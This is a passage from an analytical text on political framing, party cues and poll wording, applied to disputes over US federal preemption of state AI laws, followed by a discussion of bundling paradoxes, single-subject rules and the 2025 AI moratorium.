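A party cue is information about where a party stands, without any reason to agree. Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) tested cues and frames together. When they described the parties as not far apart, people sided with the stronger argument. When they described the parties as sharply divided, people followed their own party even if the other side's argument was stronger, and felt more confident in their opinion.

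Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether voters follow their party or the party follows its voters. Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard (2021) found two unusually clear cases in Denmark, when parties suddenly reversed their positions on unemployment benefits and early retirement. They interviewed the same people in five rounds around these reversals, so they knew what each person thought beforehand. The parties' supporters immediately and substantially changed their opinions to match the new position, even when it contradicted what they had believed.

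This is stronger evidence than most of Lenz's American cases, because a party that reverses itself suddenly is unlikely to be responding to a gradual shift among its voters. But it doesn't show that a cue alone was enough. A party that reverses itself also explains why, so its loyal supporters got the cue together with a frame from a source they trust. The evidence is also limited to two welfare benefits in one country.

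The Danish cases, like Lenz's, suggest that heresthetic may fail when it relies on a divisive issue to split a party's supporters, because those supporters may stay loyal. But the same loyalty gives party leaders great power over what a majority appears to want, and a rival's frame does little to limit that power.

### The size of the effect

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames, and the effects on behaviour were negligible. They conclude that elites have a limited ability to influence citizens by framing issues, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars think.

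An effect that is small in statistical terms can still be large in politics. By the usual convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely opinions are spread) and a medium one is about half. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided, a small effect moves support from 50% to about 58%, and a medium one moves it to about 69%. However, the averages come largely from experiments that make people read a message and question them soon afterwards, when conditions most favour the frame.

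The result on behaviour matters more to Riker's argument, because a vote is a behaviour. Field experiments are consistent with it. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 of them on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found persuasion only in rare circumstances. One was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side spent heavily to identify voters who would object to it. Another was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

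The first exception resembles what Riker's herestheticians do, but it also shows how much effort the maneuver takes when voters already have a party to guide them. Voters in referendums and members of small bodies are less protected against it, because they may have no party cue to follow. Magnuson only needed to change enough senators' minds to pass one amendment that day.

### What a rival frame cannot undo

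Competition works well against the kind of heresthetic that changes how much weight voters give each issue. If party W emphasizes issue 2 and party D makes an equally strong case for the importance of issue 1, the weights return to about where they started and D keeps bloc N. This works only if D notices the threat in time and reaches the same voters.

Often the losing side can't do that. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied ballot measures on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, the kind of issue that Chong and Druckman later tested in the laboratory. They argue that real campaigns often fail to provide balanced debate, because only one side campaigns or because the two sides have unequal organisation and money. Suppose 60% of voters favour a measure if they hear only the case for it, and 40% if they hear both sides. If the opponents can afford to reach everyone, the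 measure gets 40% and fails. If they reach only a quarter of the voters, it gets 55% and passes. Money can therefore decide a vote even if repeating a frame to the same person has no effect, because it determines how many people hear any reply.

Argument also can't remove an option from the ballot or change the order of the votes. Once Powell had offered his amendment, House members could argue for school aid however they liked, but they still had to vote on the amendment first.

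The hardest case for defenders of majority rule is a debate in which both sides accept the same definition of the issue. Suppose the two sides in Ben's city argue only about free speech and safety, with equally strong frames. Ben's attitude is +1, so he supports the rally. But he would rate it −5 on the cost of policing, which nobody has mentioned. If he gave all three considerations equal weight, his attitude would be −1, and he would oppose the rally. The balanced debate therefore left Ben with a view he might reject if he thought about the matter more fully.

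American welfare policy in the 1990s may be a real example. Bill Clinton campaigned in 1992 on a promise to "end welfare as we know it", and Republican leaders wanted to go further. The two sides fought hard over work requirements and time limits, but both treated dependence on benefits as the main problem. Welfare could also have been defined as help for the poor, which was far more popular in the General Social Survey. Many Democrats in Congress objected to the reform, but the "help for the poor" definition had much weaker sponsors than the one the party leaders shared.

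Riker's losers are a partial remedy because they have a reason to raise what the accepted definition omits, as Magnuson did. The remedy fails when the people who would gain from a new definition have no senator, party or newspaper to propose it. A framing experiment won't reveal this gap if its designers take their frames from the existing debate. Researchers could look for these gaps by asking people for their reasons before showing them any frame, then checking which reasons no party is using.

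## Why polls on AI regulation disagree

Researchers who run framing experiments choose wordings to compare them, but the people who pay for polls in a political dispute often have a side. During the 2025 fight over preemption in the United States, a technology trade group announced that three-quarters of voters wanted a single national AI policy, while a family-policy think tank announced that voters opposed blocking state AI laws by three to one. Both figures match the answers voters gave to the questions they were asked.

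### What the pollsters asked

Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters in June 2025 for the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), commissioned by TechNet, which represents technology executives. Voters chose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no "don't know" option. The national policy won by 71% to 29%. Morning Consult repeated the question later in the survey, after questions about China, startups and the 1,000 or so AI bills in state legislatures, and the result was 76% to 24%. That November, it asked the question twice in the same way in a survey of 1,978 voters for TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), and support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%.

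For the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years", the moratorium that the Senate soon struck out of the budget bill. Of these, 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. In November YouGov asked about adding a block on state regulation to a military spending bill, and the institute's *Poll* reports 57% against, 19% in favour and 24% unsure. Dropping the ten-year limit and moving the provision to a military bill barely changed the result, so voters were probably not objecting to those details.

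Other opponents of the moratorium got similar results. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), and 59% opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Common Sense Media, which advises families on children's media, had organised 77 groups against the moratorium.

### Why one electorate can give both answers

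The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the original moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws without putting a federal rule in their place. When Congress overrode state laws in the past, it usually supplied such a rule. So voters in TechNet's poll compared national rules with state rules, while voters in the Institute's poll compared state rules with a ban on them and no federal replacement. Neither poll offered the option of a federal minimum that states may exceed.

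Demand Progress, an advocacy group opposed to preemption, did offer that option in its online poll of likely voters in November 2025, *National AI Toplines* (2025). A federal minimum with extra state rules got 53%, a single national standard that states could not add to got 34%, and 13% of respondents were not sure.

All of these results could come from the same 100 voters, if they ranked the options like this:

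| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Federal minimum | National rules only | State rules only | No rules |
| 30 | State rules only | Federal minimum | National rules only | No rules |
| 25 | National rules only | No rules | Federal minimum | State rules only |
| 15 | National rules only | Federal minimum | State rules only | No rules |

The next table compares their votes with the polls, leaving out people who were not sure.

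| Choice | The 100 voters | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| National rules only, or state rules only | 70–30 | 71–29 (TechNet) |
| No rules, or state rules only | 25–75 | 25–75 (Institute for Family Studies) |
| National rules only, or federal minimum | 40–60 | 39–61 (Demand Progress) |

The federal minimum is the Condorcet winner. Head to head, it beats national rules by 60 to 40, state rules by 70 to 30 and no rules by 75 to 25. But only 30 voters rank it first, so national rules would lead with 40 in a poll that asked for a single favourite. A poll's sponsor can use heresthetic to get the answer it wants from these voters by choosing which options to leave out.

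The example also shows a weakness in TechNet's question. "A single national development policy" could mean national rules only or a federal minimum, and in the example either one beats state rules by 70 to 30, so the result can't show which kind voters want. TechNet's survey suggests that many people had the looser kind in mind, since 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". At least 41% of the sample must have both preferred the national policy and agreed with that statement, so they had not endorsed a law that stops states from acting.

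The rankings are invented, and others would fit the polls equally well. But in November, 71% of the voters TechNet polled chose the national policy the first time, and 57% of those the Institute polled opposed blocking the states. If both samples represent the same electorate, at least 28% of voters would have given both answers under any rankings that fit.

### How much each part of the wording matters

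TechNet's majority looks larger because the question offering a choice between one policy and 50 had no "don't know" option. Just before it, Morning Consult asked whether a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the rest of the world, and 22% answered "don't know". If the same 22% had been able to give that answer to the next question, and everyone else had divided 71 to 29, the national policy would have won by about 55% to 23%. That is still a clear lead, but it is about the same size as the Institute's lead on the other side. Removing the unsure respondents from the Institute's June poll raises opposition from 55% to 75%.

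Earlier questions had a smaller effect. Between the two times they were asked about the national policy, the voters TechNet surveyed heard about a "fragmented system" of state laws and the need to beat China. They also responded to a list of statements that all favoured a national standard or easier innovation. One question mentioned that federal regulation might be too slow, but asked only how worried people were about startups. Support for the national policy rose by about four points, and by nearly the same amount in the November survey. Morning Consult had also raised the race with China before first asking about the policy, so we don't know what voters would have said unprompted. The summary of the June survey states that the 76% came after voters had learned about the laws. In November, the press release from TechNet (2025) gave the 75% without saying so.

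A policy's popularity also depends on what the pollster contrasts it with. The phrase "50 individual states" suggests confusion before respondents have thought about the rules themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adults. Asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, about 20 points fewer than in TechNet's polls. This survey came later and covered all adult citizens, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But the Annenberg question is milder, because a government can take the lead without stopping others from acting.

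If voters disliked the moratorium only because it replaced state laws with nothing, a ban on state laws should be more popular when it comes with a federal standard. Demand Progress asked about this in three ways. The first number in each cell below is the share who would let states make their own rules.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill in Congress to prevent state AI laws | 52–35 | 57–30 | 47–41 |
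| Federal minimum, or a single national standard | 53–34 | 61–24 | 38–46 |
| Federal standard with transparency rules for large AI companies | 56–31 | 64–22 | 44–40 |

A federal standard did not make the ban more popular overall, and Democrats favoured state laws by a wider margin in each question. Republicans narrowly favoured state laws at first, then preferred a single standard by eight points, then narrowly favoured state laws again when the federal standard came with transparency rules. With leads this small in a subgroup, some of the movement may be chance. The Republican swing to a single standard might also be a considered response to a better option, or a response to party cues. Respondents had by then answered several questions that described preemption as a fight between Republicans and Democrats over the military budget. Demand Progress changed the options and the cues together,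 so its poll can't separate their effects. Only 1,529 of the 2,257 respondents answered the question about the federal minimum, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject.

Sponsors influence poll results through these choices. Common Sense Media reported that 81% of voters agreed "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Among Republicans, 78% agreed, but only 50% opposed the moratorium when asked about it directly. People who agree with a slogan may not have a view on the bill behind it. TechNet's list of statements has the same flaw.

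In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (2026), Michael Toscano and Lyman Stone of the Institute for Family Studies tried to word their questions neutrally to avoid this problem. In their national and six-state survey of almost 6,200 people, 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI at home and in business. As evidence that the survey was fair, they note that several respondents complained of a bias towards the AI industry. That is weak evidence, because someone who hates AI may see a neutral question as friendly to it.

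### Questions whose wording hardly mattered

In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing risks to society, and 69% were in favour. It gave no argument against a pause, so YouGov tested the wording in a second poll by dividing respondents into three groups:

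| What respondents read before the question | Support for a pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% |
| The case for a pause | 61% |
| The cases for and against | 60% |

YouGov concluded that these wordings made little difference. Support varied more between its two polls than among the three groups. The version that gave only the case for a pause had 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second.

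Other wordings mattered more. AI Impacts, a research group, lists polls from 2023 in which support for a pause ranged from 49% to 80%. The 49% was for "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which is a stricter policy. In two YouGov polls, support for a six-month pause was 56% and 80%. The listed answers add up to 76% in the first, leaving 24% who gave no opinion, and to 99% in the second. Among people who took a side in the first poll, support was 74%, so a forced choice could account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two polls.

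In the three-way test, YouGov changed the reasons people read, but the choice was always between a pause and no pause. In the preemption polls, the sponsors changed the choice itself. Wording can also make little difference when a question asks about a broad concern. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, reports that 83% of Americans in 2018 agreed that AI needs careful management, with no significant difference when the question asked about robots instead. By 2023 the figure was 91%. But almost any policy, including TechNet's and the Institute's, could be described as "careful management".

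### Experiments with messages about AI

Polls by different sponsors vary in too many ways to show the effect of a single message, but experiments can isolate it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some Americans a short text on how AI can save energy and others a text on how much energy it uses. A control group read neither. The 2,142 participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

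| Measure | No text | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 9 | 29 | −21 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | 42 | 37 | 47 |

The texts reversed the average belief about the environment but moved support for regulation by only about five points in either direction on a 200-point scale. The drop after the positive text was too small to rule out chance. The rise after the negative text passed only a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test, though the researchers had committed to it in advance. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

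A larger experiment from May 2024 used mock news articles of about 400 words. Americans who read about AI's risks to jobs, health care, safety and education rated the importance of federal regulation 0.21 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read only a definition of AI. Those who read about AI's benefits became more favourable to developing it, but no less favourable to regulating it.

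In both experiments, one-sided messages changed support for regulation by about 3% of the scale. People answered soon after reading and saw no reply from the other side, conditions that usually exaggerate the effect of a frame. Support for regulation is evidently firmer than beliefs about what AI will do. This finding can't be extended to preemption, because neither experiment asked who should regulate.

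A conjoint experiment reduces the influence of any single comparison. Respondents choose between two policies whose features vary at random, and researchers count how often people pick a policy with each feature. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The policies differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Before choosing, respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks.

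People chose policies that put safety first about 12 points more often than those that put innovation first, roughly 56% to 44%. These figures understate the preference because they include pairs in which both policies had the same goal. Where the goals differed, about 60% must have picked safety. The preference is real but much smaller than the 86% to 7% split that Common Sense Media got by contrasting protecting children with avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. In the pooled results, the other two features mattered about a quarter as much. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules. The researchers did not test state rules against federal ones.

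### Giving people the arguments first

Most pollsters try to record the opinions people already have. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2024) instead uses a "policymaking simulation", in which people read a briefing and judge arguments for and against a proposal before they decide.

For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered whether new AI programs should have to pass tests before companies or governments use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing. At least 43% must have found both opening arguments convincing, one about preventing harm and the other about slowing innovation. These people had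 considerations on both sides, like the woman in the poverty spending example. In the end 79% favoured the tests, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, and 20% opposed them.

A year earlier, 81% had favoured the tests, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts from both sides had reviewed the briefings and arguments, but the briefing compared the tests to those for new drugs before respondents read any arguments. An opponent of testing might fairly object to that comparison. Some of the support was also reluctant, as only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable".

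In the Demand Progress poll, 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, and 7% would let developers decide for themselves. The Program's proposal was slightly different, and 20% rejected it after hearing the opposing case, with no "not sure" option. The shorter Demand Progress poll therefore understated the opposition, though it was right about which side had the majority.

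Preemption was not among the five domestic AI proposals in the Program's 2025 survey. The method would suit it well, because a briefing could explain that a national policy may or may not leave room for state laws. The pollster would still have to decide which options to include.

### What holds up in the polls of 2026

By 2026 several pollsters with different interests had asked whether government should do more about AI. The Annenberg survey found that 65% of Americans thought government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. For the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in the state in October. Nearly seven in ten wanted the US government to do more rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026)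 describes a July poll that found support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in late October more than 70% of voters in those states put safety measures ahead of winning the AI race.

This majority has held up under every wording so far, including the Program's opposing arguments, and it exists in both parties, but its size is less certain. In the Annenberg survey, 53% of Republicans want more regulation, compared with 61% in Georgia, and 84% support the Program's proposal on testing. The figure a journalist quotes as "Republican support for AI regulation" therefore depends mostly on which question was asked.

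Republicans' views on preemption are even less clear. In the Institute's November 2025 poll, Trump voters opposed adding it to the military bill by 43% to 25%. In the Demand Progress poll that month, Republicans preferred a single national standard to a federal minimum by 46% to 38%. Toscano and Stone described a candidate to respondents, assigning the candidate's party and position at random. Nationally, Republicans were roughly neutral about candidates who supported limits on state AI laws, but more hostile to them in the six states the researchers studied closely.

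There is no stable majority on the pace of development either. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. That is well below the share who want regulation, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a pause.

These polls also don't show how much weight voters give the issue. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) covers a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from political groups backed by AI companies. One of the survey's sponsors campaigns for strict regulation, and the question raised AI money without mentioning anything else voters might care about. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics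 of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group, expects the price of petrol and groceries to matter more to most voters.

The polls are least helpful on a question Congress still has to settle, whether federal law should override state AI laws. Blair Levin, a former federal telecommunications official, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats would refuse a bill that broadly overrides state laws, and that Trump was unlikely to sign one that leaves them in place. A more useful poll would ask voters to rank all four options in the example, with "not sure" available, and would ask this question first to a random half of the sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect like the one in TechNet's surveys, each half would need about 1,900 people, nearly as many as TechNet's whole sample.

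## Does voting on issues separately reveal what the majority wants?

A pollster can ask about federal and state AI rules in one question or in two, and a legislature makes a similar choice when it decides what to put in a bill. A bundle is several issues decided by a single vote, such as a budget or a party's programme. Voting on a bundle and voting on each item separately can both fail to show what the majority wants, though separate votes seem more reliable.

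### A package that wins although every part loses

Suppose five voters choose between party X and party Y, which take opposite sides on three issues. Each voter picks the party they agree with on more issues.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

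Party X wins the election, although a majority agrees with Party Y on every issue. Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, credits this example to the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt. They published it in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties who thought that mixing issues in one contest leads to mischief.

Both parties can claim a majority. Three of the five voters prefer X's programme as a whole, but Y's programme matches 9 of the voters' 15 opinions. The counts differ because Y's supporters agree with it on all three issues, while X's supporters agree with X on only two.

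The voters' preferences also form a cycle. If X's programme switches to Y's position on issue 1, the new version beats the old one 3 to 2. Switching on issue 2 as well wins by 3 to 2, and so does then switching on issue 3. The programme is now identical to Y's, but X's original programme beats it 3 to 2. Kelly proves that whenever the paradox occurs with three issues, none of the eight possible programmes is a Condorcet winner.

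Kelly estimated how often the paradox would occur if opinions were random. With three issues, it appeared in 1.5% of simulated electorates of five voters and 3.6% of those with 21. With seven issues, the rate stayed below 0.7%. Elections almost never produce enough information to check how often real parties win this way.

### Separate votes that approve what nobody wants

Suppose three school trustees are considering a gym, a laboratory and a hall. One wants the gym and the laboratory, another the gym and the hall, and the third the laboratory and the hall. They all prefer any two buildings to fewer, but rank building all three last because it would bankrupt the school. If they vote on each building separately, each passes 2 to 1, and the school gets everyone's last choice. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter, describes the same problem with three roommates who vote to buy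 a grill, a foosball table and faster internet.

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker analysed results of this kind in *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998). They prove that voting on each issue separately selects the combination with the highest score, where each ballot adds a point for every issue on which it agrees with the combination and subtracts a point for every issue on which it disagrees. In the trustees' case, building everything gets one point from each ballot, for a total of 3. Building only the gym and the laboratory gets 3 points from the trustee who wants exactly those two and loses a point on each of the other ballots, for a total of 1. This scoring counts a hall as equally desirable whether or not the school also builds a gym and a laboratory.

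Voting on issues separately does not reveal what a majority of these trustees wants, because their preferences are nonseparable. What they want on one issue depends on how other issues are decided. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give the example of a voter considering longer prison sentences and new prisons. She would like both, but she thinks the prisons are already overcrowded, so her next choice is neither, then new prisons alone, and last longer sentences alone. If she votes on each proposal separately, she cannot express this ranking, and she has to guess whether the prisons will pass before she can decide how to vote on the sentences.

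The majority cycle among Ines, Tom and Ruth has the same structure. If they vote on "park over library?", "library over road?" and "road over park?", each person says yes to two of the questions and each says no to a different one. Every question gets a majority of yes votes, although no one with consistent preferences could say yes to all three. Brams and colleagues show that every majority cycle is a case of their paradox.

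Their best-known real case comes from California's ballot of November 1990, which had 28 statewide propositions. None of the roughly 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted for the combination that won there, which is less surprising than it sounds because 268 million combinations were possible. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are more informative. Voters passed two and rejected the third, a result that matched fewer than 6% of ballots, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. Ballots record only a first choice, so the mixed outcome may have been many voters' second choice, and the figures don't prove that people disliked it.

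Voting in sequence helps. If the trustees know they have approved the gym and the laboratory before they consider the hall, they will all vote against the hall. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, find that sequential voting and vote trading both prevent a group from choosing an outcome that everyone ranks below all the others. Legislatures can use both methods more easily than voters in a referendum, who mark the whole ballot at once. But whoever sets the order of the trustees' votes also decides which building the school goes without.

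According to *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, voting on issues separately selects the Condorcet winner if one exists and every voter's preferences are separable. The trustees' preferences are not all separable, and the five voters choosing between X and Y have no Condorcet winner. Nobody can tell from the ballots alone whether either condition holds, so whoever decides whether to bundle the issues can change the result undetected.

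### Nonseparable preferences and new issues

Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, connect this problem to Riker's idea of beating a majority by raising a new issue. They assume that two candidates have fixed positions on the original issue and that one is winning on it. If all voters have separable preferences, the leader can always keep the lead by copying the challenger's position on any new issue. In the example of the 100 voters, party D did this by moving to bloc N's position, and it won again by 60 to 40 as long as no third party entered.

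Copying a rival's promise can fail if voters' preferences are nonseparable. Suppose the leader promises to keep taxes where they are, and the challenger, who wants to raise them, adds a promise of new schools. Some voters will pay higher taxes for new schools but think that new schools without higher taxes would lead to ruinous debt. The leader gains nothing with these voters by promising schools too. A challenger whose promise the leader cannot copy effectively may win a lasting advantage, so linked issues are more useful to challengers than unrelated ones.

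To find out how many people think this way, Lacy and Niou used a 2004 American survey, which 1,308 people answered in its first round. Respondents said whether they wanted taxes to rise or fall. Later they answered again, supposing first that the government cut education spending by 25% and then that it raised spending by 25%. People whose answer on taxes depended on the change in education spending have nonseparable preferences. The survey covered 12 issues in pairs, and a substantial portion of the public had such preferences on a variety of them. Some people may have changed their answers through carelessness.

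### Why a majority might want bundles

Separate votes also ignore how much people care. Suppose each of three legislators has a project that is worth 5 points to their own district and -2 points to each of the other two. Each project fails by 2 to 1 on its own, although it would do more good than harm. If two of the legislators trade votes, both of their projects pass. Their districts each gain 5 points and lose 2, while the third loses 4, so the three districts gain 2 overall. Vote trading lets a minority with a strong interest win something that a mildly opposed majority would refuse. Putting both projects in one bill enforces the deal, because neither legislator can get the other's vote and then break the promise.

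The same bargain can be harmful. The next table shows what happens if the other districts lose 3 points from each project instead of 2. The last column shows the result if every pair of legislators makes such a trade over two projects of their own, so that six projects pass.

| Cost to each other district | Each trader | Third legislator | All three together | Each legislator after three trades |
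|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | +3 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 points | +2 | −6 | −2 | −2 |

In the bottom row, every trade benefits the two legislators who make it, yet all three end up worse off than if nobody had traded. A pair that gave up its own trade while the others went ahead would do even worse, with −4 each. Riker and Brams described this trap in 1973. A bundle may therefore help or harm the majority, depending on costs and benefits that don't appear in the vote.

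In 1993 the House passed President Bill Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but Brams and colleagues count only 18% of members as voting for both. No Republican supported the budget, and most Democrats opposed the trade agreement. Separate votes allowed Clinton to assemble a different majority for each. If he had combined the measures in one bill, some members might have accepted the half they disliked, but others might have rejected the whole bill.

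### Rules against bundling

In the United States, 43 state constitutions limit each law to one subject. New Jersey's 1844 constitution included such a rule to avoid the "improper influences" that can result from mixing unrelated matters in one act. Single-subject rules are meant to stop legislators from trading votes or hiding an unpopular measure in a popular bill, and to let everyone see what a bill does.

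Courts disagree about what counts as a single subject. California's supreme court requires the parts of a measure to be "reasonably germane" to one another, and in 1982 it upheld a crime initiative that covered bail, evidence, sentencing and school safety. Florida's supreme court requires a "logical and natural oneness of purpose", and in 1984 it kept a limit on government revenue off the ballot because the measure dealt with taxes, user fees and bonds. Florida's measure would have had a single subject if the court had defined subjects as broadly as "crime", while a definition as narrow as "user fees" would have split California's into many. A drafter can therefore choose a title broad enough to cover everything in a bill, and a judge who dislikes the bill can define its subject more narrowly.

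The law professor Michael Gilbert (2006) tried to give the rule a clearer purpose. He distinguished logrolls, in which provisions that lack a majority pass because their supporters combine, from riders, in which an unpopular provision passes because it is attached to something popular. He argued that courts should use the rule against riders and leave logrolls alone, since logrolls often benefit more people. The legislators' trade in the top row of the table would survive this test, but so would the one in the bottom row. The judge would also have to know which provisions could have passed on their own, when no separate vote was held to show it. Killer amendments are hard to identify for the same reason.

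The rule raises a different problem for citizens' initiatives, which voters propose by petition and decide at the ballot. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2008) describe initiatives as a way to unbundle issues that elections combine. Suppose 60% of voters want a deposit on drinks bottles, but hardly anyone chooses a governor for that reason. Both parties can side with the bottling companies and lose few votes, so the majority will never get its way by electing candidates. An initiative lets voters decide on the deposit separately. However, initiatives can also separate issues that belong together, as when voters limit taxes in one and order more spending in another.

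Cooter and Gilbert (2010) proposed a test for initiatives based on separability. If most voters would decide each part the same way whatever happened to the other, the parts belong in separate initiatives. If voters' views on one part depend on the other, the drafters may combine them. The test would allow one initiative on both prisons and sentences, but it would prevent the drafters of a popular measure from adding an unrelated one. A large electorate can't negotiate trades as legislators can, so unrelated bundles are also less justified on a ballot than in a legislature.

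Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka replied that judges would have trouble finding out whether voters' preferences are separable. A survey like Lacy and Niou's could supply some evidence, but the wording of the questions could affect the answers. Hasen and Matsusaka also had reason to distrust judges with a flexible standard. Matsusaka and Hasen (2010) studied how appellate judges in five states ruled on initiatives between 1997 and 2006, and used each judge's party to estimate whether they would favour the policy. In states that enforced the single-subject rule aggressively, judges upheld 83% of the initiatives they were likely to favour and 42% of those they were likely to oppose. In states with lenient enforcement, party mattered little.

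A judge's party is an imperfect measure of the judge's view of a particular initiative, but errors in that measure would normally make the gap look smaller than it is. A strict rule against bundling therefore moves some of the power to manipulate from those who draft measures to the judges who review them.

### The AI moratorium in the budget bill

Congress has no general rule limiting a bill to a single subject. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that combined tax cuts, changes to Medicaid and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. In that case the bill would have failed by 214 to 215, unless party leaders had persuaded someone else.

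Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. In exchange, the Byrd Rule allows senators to remove provisions not directly related to the budget. This works like a single-subject rule with the budget as the subject. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken the Byrd Rule, so Senator Ted Cruz's version tied the moratorium to federal money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* describes an optional $500 million AI programme for states, and reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that the provision complied. The drafters had turned a question about who may regulate AI into a question about spending.

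The Senate could still vote on the provision separately, and on 1 July it removed the moratorium by 99 to 1. Cruz himself voted to remove it. He had negotiated a shorter ban with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she withdrew her support, and the provision was certain to fail by the time of the vote. The tally therefore exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in every form. It does suggest that the moratorium could not pass the Senate on its own, although it had passed the House in a bundle.

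Later that year Republican leaders and the White House tried to add preemption to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members of both parties objected, and the final text left it out. In Gilbert's terms the provision was a rider, because few members would vote against the whole bill to stop it. A law that replaces state rules with federal ones is harder to classify. A member of Congress who would accept preemption only in return for strong federal rules has nonseparable preferences, which two separate votes would misrepresent. Yet adding a federal standard did not make preemption more popular overall in the Demand Progress poll, so under Cooter and Gilbert's test the two might count as separate subjects for voters.

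### Preemption in late 2026

After the defence bill, the president tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

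Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a House bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cybersecurity threats (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). That extension could attract members who care little about state AI laws, although nobody has tested whether it does.

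The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is narrower. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would protect state laws on children's safety and on businesses that use AI systems.

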